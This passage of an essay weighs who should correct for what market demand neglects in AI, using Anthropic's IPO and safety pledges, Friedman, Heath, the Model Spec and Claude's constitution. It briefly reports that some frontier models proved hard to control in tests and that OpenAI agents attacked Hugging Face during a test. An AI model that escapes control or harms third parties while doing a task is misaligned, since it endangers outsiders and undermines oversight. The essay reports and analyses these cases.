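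The stock market is a rough check on how much all this restrains a company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its duty to balance profit with public benefit. Investors who expected this duty to require very expensive sacrifices should have paid less, but Anthropic's share sale was the largest in history. The buyers must have expected either small sacrifices or enormous profits despite them.

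### What Anthropic has given up

When Amodei replied to Calvin in October, he listed nine decisions from the previous year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Mythos is probably the best example. Anthropic delayed its general release until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it. Amodei estimated that this lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also mentioned Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and its safeguards against biological weapons, which are so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Claude.

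Mowshowitz agrees that the nine decisions were costly, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. For example, a company that released a tool for breaking into banks might expect lawsuits and a government ban, so part of the delay to Mythos may have been ordinary prudence. Even so, it's hard to explain all nine as good business.

Calvin's list supports the opposite view. Four items concern how fast Anthropic is moving, including deals for $500 billion in computing power and the fact that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these are ordinary business. How much they harm the mission depends on whether Anthropic makes its competitors hurry, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

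The most serious item is Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching precautions to the dangers of its models. Earlier versions committed the company to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance that the risks were under control. The new version drops this commitment. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The argument about rivals supports him, since stopping does little good if a less careful company takes over. But Anthropic already believed this when it made the commitment in 2023. A promise to stop is easy to make while dangerous models are years away, and Anthropic dropped its promise as those models were arriving, as one would expect if commercial pressure had changed the company's aims. It may also have concluded, after more than two years, that its competitors would never make and keep the same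 promise. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, and in either case the promise no longer restrains the company.

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories, who soon numbered more than 1,000, write that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors while quietly weakening its pledges, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, prominent safety researchers, and people who want AI developed as fast as possible.

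That breadth makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's complaint, but it also leaves unclear what the signatories want Anthropic to do instead. Someone who wants AI sooner and someone who wants it banned can both dislike a company that claims to be the responsible one. Responding to critics in general, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company wants to show that it can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and "make safety something on which AI companies compete" (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). This restates the strategy but doesn't address the charge that the pledges got weaker.

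### When the public benefit becomes expensive

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly." Anthropic and OpenAI may both be close to facing it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many of their employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have proved very hard to control in tests. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told her they fear executives will choose profits over safety.

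Worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so these accounts may exaggerate how common the worry is. But employees who own stock would lose money if their company held back its best product, which makes their doubts more credible than the same doubts from a competitor.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

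Refusing to release a model could be a smaller sacrifice than it appears. If Anthropic kept its strongest model from customers but used it to write code and design the next one, it would lose some sales now but might earn them back later with a better product. The public would still face some of the danger, because "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. The company would lose much more money if it stopped using the model itself, or put off training the next one for a year, while its rivals went ahead.

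## Who should correct for what demand leaves out

A company that would lose so much by being careful may be the wrong judge of how careful to be. Legislators or its shareholders could decide instead. The company could also hold itself to a stricter code than the law requires, or train its models to look after people who aren't customers.

Anyone who overrides demand faces the objection that they are substituting their own judgement for the customers'. The objection is stronger when they are protecting customers from themselves than when they are protecting someone else. A company that cuts off the man with the companion chatbot at eleven overrules him about his own evening. If it stops Ana from writing fake reviews of Dee's café, it protects Dee's income, which was never Ana's to decide. Following demand wouldn't be neutral in that case either, because it would give no weight to Dee's $60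 loss. But somebody still has to decide how much that loss matters, and if the company's executives decide, neither woman had any say in choosing them.

### Leaving it to the law

In a 1970 article for the New York Times Magazine, Milton Friedman argued that executives should make as much money as they can within the rules of the game, by which he meant open competition without deception or fraud. If an executive spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, the money comes from shareholders' returns, customers' prices or employees' wages. Friedman compared this to a tax, because an unelected executive decides how much to take from people and how to spend it. The executive may also spend it badly, since running a company well doesn't make anyone an expert on public policy.

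Some people replied that the problems were too urgent to wait for politicians. Friedman answered that these people had failed to persuade a majority of voters and were trying to get their way undemocratically.

He did accept that people could set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as running a hospital, and that its managers wouldn't aim at profit. That weakens his objection in Anthropic's case, since its investors could read in the prospectus that directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. But users and outsiders never agreed to let those directors decide what is good for them.

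Friedman's argument works only if legislators make good rules in time. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes quickly. A Chinese model nearly matched the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos within about eight months, and few legislatures can write and pass a law that fast.

Companies also influence the rules. If a safety law would cost a company $1 billion in profit, and $20 million of lobbying would give the company an even chance of defeating it, lobbying has an expected gain of $480 million. Lobbying is also legal, so an executive who followed Friedman's advice would lobby. A law is a weaker check on a company that helped decide its contents. OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda in June that covers the safety and accountability of its most advanced models, as well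 as young people's safety, jobs and energy. This isn't improper, and legislators need the companies' expertise. But someone in Dee's position is unlikely to have a policy agenda or anyone to promote it.

National laws also leave out many of the people AI affects. Friedman preferred legislators to executives because voters choose legislators. But a farmer in Malawi can't vote for Congress, so Congress represents him no more than OpenAI's board does.

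The United States currently relies heavily on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

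A joint promise has a clear advantage over individual restraint because none of the six companies falls behind the others by paying for an audit. But companies may have to choose their auditors a month before anyone settles the minimum standards, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to go easy on it. Breaking a voluntary commitment isn't necessarily illegal, and Chinese developers haven't made this one. Friedman also expected executives to respect ethical custom, which presumably includes keeping promises, but he wouldn't have expected them to promise more than suited their shareholders.

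### Refusing to profit from market failures

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath agrees with Friedman that companies may compete for profit. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that society allows this because competition tends to produce efficient results. That reason doesn't justify making money in ways that undermine efficiency, such as polluting or exploiting customers' ignorance. Legislators can't ban every such method, because laws are clumsy and expensive to enforce. Heath therefore wants companies to avoid these methods even when they are legal, a position he calls the market failures approach.

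Heath's approach forbids an AI company to sell the persistent version of the price-collecting agent, which earned the company $15 more per sale than the careful one but did $170 more expected damage to other people's websites. A company whose own tests show that its chatbot flatters people about their relationships must remove the flattery, even if users haven't noticed it and renew more often. Heath also thinks companies shouldn't oppose regulation that corrects market failures, so he would forbid much of the lobbying that Friedman's rule permits.

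The legitimacy objection is weaker here than in most cases where a company acts on its own moral judgment, because the company doesn't have to decide what makes a good life. It has to estimate what customers would buy if they knew what the company knows and had to pay for the damage to others. That estimate could still be badly wrong, for example about how much an accusation of theft harms a man.

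Competition is a harder problem because a rival could sell the persistent agent for $70 and leave the shop $60 better off, while the careful agent leaves it only $30 better off. If the shop switches, the careful company loses the sale and the websites are still damaged. Correcting one market failure can also make a market less efficient if others remain, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956. For example, a company with market power already sells to too few people, and the cost of extra precautions might lead it to raise its price further.

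Heath's approach also doesn't correct for much of what demand neglects. A company may build the investors' paperwork tool instead of the farmers' crop-disease tool, because doing so exploits nobody's ignorance and harms no outsider. Heath leaves poverty mainly to governments, which doesn't help if the investors and the farmers live under different ones. His ban on profiting from market failures doesn't oblige a company to build the storm-forecasting model that would save people on the coast $200 million. It isn't clear that the companion chatbot violates his rules, since the man who stays up with it knows what he is getting.

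Heath's approach only partly covers harm to future people. It applies when a company risks a catastrophe to launch sooner, because future people bear some of that risk. But it doesn't determine how much precaution is enough. A $50 million safeguard that would prevent a billion dollars of harm a century from now is efficient at a discount rate of 1% and wasteful at 5%, and the idea of efficiency doesn't settle which rate the company should use.

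### What shareholders want

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales object to a different part of Friedman's argument. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they point out that shareholders also have ethical concerns, and may want their company to give up some profit. Friedman would let the company earn the money and leave shareholders to give it away. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if the harm is easy to undo. In their example, Walmart sells high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings could donate their dividends to gun control, but stopping the sales would probably be much more effective.

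Applied to AI, their argument supports overriding demand more strongly for safety than for reducing poverty. If a company builds the investors' tool, its shareholders can still send each farmer $5 from the profits, but no donation can undo a catastrophe.

Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on such questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1.5 trillion could earn another $100 million by doing $300 million of harm to outsiders. If the plan were blocked, a woman with $15,000 of the company's shares would lose $1. Outsiders would avoid $300 million of harm and other shareholders would lose almost $100 million, so everyone else combined would be about $200 million better off. Even if she values a dollar to someone else at only one cent to herself, that gain is worth about $2 million to her, and she votes to block the plan. A founder who owns 5% would lose $5 million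 if it were blocked. If he cares about others as much as she does, he would value their gain at about $2 million and vote for the plan.

Voting ethically costs each small shareholder almost nothing. Selling their shares in protest would achieve much less, since someone with fewer ethical concerns could buy them.

But shareholders are not representative of humanity. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own roughly nine tenths of household-owned shares, and each share normally carries one vote. Shareholder voting therefore gives rich people even more weight than market demand does, because people with no savings still spend money. Many poorer people who own shares hold them through pension funds, whose managers usually cast the votes.

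Outside shareholders also have little power at Anthropic, because of its founders' special share and its Trust, or at OpenAI, because of its foundation.

Letting shareholders decide would answer Friedman's complaint that executives were spending other people's money, though customers could still object that strangers' moral views were shaping their chatbot. A majority of shareholders might vote for stronger safeguards against biological weapons, but they could also vote for a chatbot that defends their religion.

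### How models treat people who aren't customers

A company can also train its model to consider outsiders. Askell and colleagues distinguish Claude's principals, those it acts for (Anthropic, operators and users), from others whose interests it should take into account. If Claude negotiates for the buyer of a house, the seller isn't a principal, so Claude should be honest and considerate towards him but shouldn't argue his side. Claude should generally follow an operator's instructions over a user's, but not if that would cause significant harm to third parties.

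Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want "but won't violate safety codes that protect others". The comparison is reasonable as advice to Claude, but it doesn't address whether Anthropic can legitimately write Claude's codes itself, when public authorities write the ones that contractors follow.

Much of that code consists of factors to weigh, including how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, and whether the user could easily find the same information elsewhere. Causing harm directly counts for more than helping someone who then causes it. Askell and colleagues assign no numerical weights to these factors. They also list damage to Anthropic's reputation and finances among the harms to weigh, but otherwise tell Claude not to favour the company's interests when deciding how to help.

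OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which was designed with the legitimacy objection in mind. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." It adds that if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's models instead follow a chain of command, in which the company's fixed rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions.

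The fixed rules protect outsiders from the worst harms. OpenAI (2025) ruled out helping with terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, child abuse and mass surveillance, among other things. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the current Model Spec, from October 2026, leaves these red lines unchanged.

Less extreme harms get much less attention. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write it, and counts first asking the user to justify the business ethically as a violation. Claude might well write the plan too, since Askell and colleagues dislike moralising. But they want Claude to take care when helping with legal activities that moderately harm others.

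The October update brings OpenAI somewhat closer to Anthropic. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. It organises the Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that these cover the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions and the circumstances of the people affected.

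Other changes point the other way. OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the fixed level to one that users can override, although Mowshowitz cites a view that this changes little in practice. While cutting style guidance, it also removed much of a section called "love humanity", and he objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. A new fixed rule does protect outsiders by requiring models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless told otherwise, even if a task looks like a test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which shows why such a rule is needed.

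The current Spec includes a case much like the angry post about the former business partner, in which a user wants to send an angry email that she might regret on reflection. The model can mention this and help her think it over, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as her decision. This respects her more than a refusal would, but it protects the recipient only if she turns out to care about hurting him. Askell and colleagues protect the recipient more directly, because they don't want Claude to help anyone make defamatory claims about real people.

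OpenAI also relies on demand to limit developers' power over users. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it gave developers broad latitude because those who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market." That is plausible when users choose the product themselves, but not when an employer chooses it for them, as when a hospital chooses it for a midwife.

### Limits on harm to any group

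Neither company specifies how much harm to a minority is too much. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a way to do so. They describe each person *n* by a list of numbers, *θ*ₙ, for how much that person cares about each feature of a model's behaviour. Another list, *ψ*, records how far the model delivers each feature. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives the person's welfare, *θ*ₙ·*ψ*. A designer then chooses the *ψ* that gives the highest value of

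∑ *w*ₙ (*θ*ₙ·*ψ*), provided that *θ*ₙ·*ψ* ≥ *b*ₙ for every person

where *w*ₙ is the weight the person gets and *b*ₙ is a floor below which their welfare must not fall. A designer can set floors for groups in the same way.

Suppose a voice assistant replies the moment a speaker pauses. Of 100 people, 90 like the speed and gain 5 units of benefit each, but the assistant keeps interrupting the other ten, who stammer, and they lose 20 each. The total is 250. A version that waits longer gives the 90 people 2 units each and does the other ten no harm, for a total of 180. A designer who maximises the total picks the fast version, but if no one may end up with a net loss, the designer has to pick the slower one, which lowers the total by 70 units.

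Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. In this example, the patient version ranks higher once each person who stammers counts for more than 1.35 times as much as anyone else. Unlike the welfare weights governments set by income, these weights depend on who would otherwise lose most, so they can also protect someone who is well off and stammers.

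They tested the idea on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. The model that was best on average and a model trained on pooled approval both left some people worse off than picking answers at random would have. Floors prevented this, but stricter floors lowered average welfare more. A small number of people accounted for this loss.

Some of those people may not have deserved the protection. "Harm" here means getting answers that go against one's preferences, so a man who wants the chatbot to insult immigrants counts as harmed when it doesn't. The method also assumes that this simple sum captures what people care about, and it protects only people whose preferences someone has measured. A company could survey farmers in Malawi, but not people who will live in 2126. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the floors "concentrate power in whoever sets them" and leave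 open who should set them. They add that companies already use this power when they choose whose approval to train on.

Edelman and colleagues think better models won't be enough if the institutions around them keep distorting what people want. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a daily user count for the company and quarterly revenue for investors. The researchers want to align AI systems and institutions together, using richer descriptions of people's values than their choices or a written list of principles can provide.

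One method they describe is to ask people what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. Their example is how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Asking for a preferred answer would split people into two camps, and asking for principles might produce slogans. Asking what to pay attention to can produce answers that people on both sides may share, such as whether the words are kind or supportive.

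This could help a company find out what outsiders want, as well as what its customers want. But Edelman and colleagues want to filter out fads, addictions and social pressure to get at people's values. They compare their approach to a grammar, which constrains how people express themselves without dictating what they say. The filter can still discard something that matters. On one view they discuss, wanting wealth doesn't count as a value because wealth is only a means to other things, but a poor farmer may want help making more money. Edelman and colleagues describe such methods as still mostly theoretical.

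### Who can overrule the decision

Anyone who corrects for what demand leaves out must judge what matters, so it is important that others can discover and reverse bad judgements.

| Who decides | Who can overrule them | What outsiders can check | Who has least say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Voters and courts | Laws and how officials enforce them | Foreigners and future people |
| Executives who follow Heath | Directors, or customers who leave | Whatever the company discloses | Outsiders the company harms |
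| Shareholders | A majority of the votes | Proposals and results | People without shares |
| Designers of a model | The company's executives | Published rules and the model's behaviour | Most users and all non-users |

Legislators are the easiest to remove but the slowest to act. Executives who follow Heath can act at once, but an outsider can hardly tell whether they held back a product out of conscience or because it wasn't ready.

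A model's design is unusually easy to inspect, because anyone can ask the model a question and compare its answer with the company's published rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI has released to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. Such tests work best where the rules are specific. Askell and colleagues concede that clear rules make violations easier to identify, but prefer to rely mostly on Claude's judgement because rules can't anticipate every situation. Relying on judgement may protect more outsiders from harms nobody foresaw, but it also makes mistakes harder to demonstrate, because showing that Claude weighed someone's interests wrongly is harder than showing that a model broke a rule.

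Testing a model against its rules can't show that the rules are good. Lawfare compares Claude's constitution to a traditional one because the values in it override other instructions. But voters or their representatives usually have a say in a country's constitution, while Anthropic can rewrite Claude's whenever it likes. The legal scholar Yuval Shany argues that if Anthropic considers the document inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version that people can use (article quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Askell and colleagues do want Claude to refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical. That is a real safeguard against bad orders, but it protects only weakly against a mistake in Anthropic's values, because Anthropic also trains Claude's values.

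Legislators could use this openness to make up for some of their slowness. They could require companies to publish how their models should treat people who aren't customers, and to pay for tests by auditors whom a public body chooses. Legislators wouldn't have to foresee each harm or write the models' rules themselves, and they could overrule a company whose rules turned out badly. A company could also ask a randomly chosen panel from many countries, including people who don't use AI, to decide questions such as how much harm to a minority is too much. The panel would have a better claim than executives to speak for outsiders, though it couldn't include people who haven't been born yet. The company would have to commit in advance to following the panel's decisions, even when they reduced sales.
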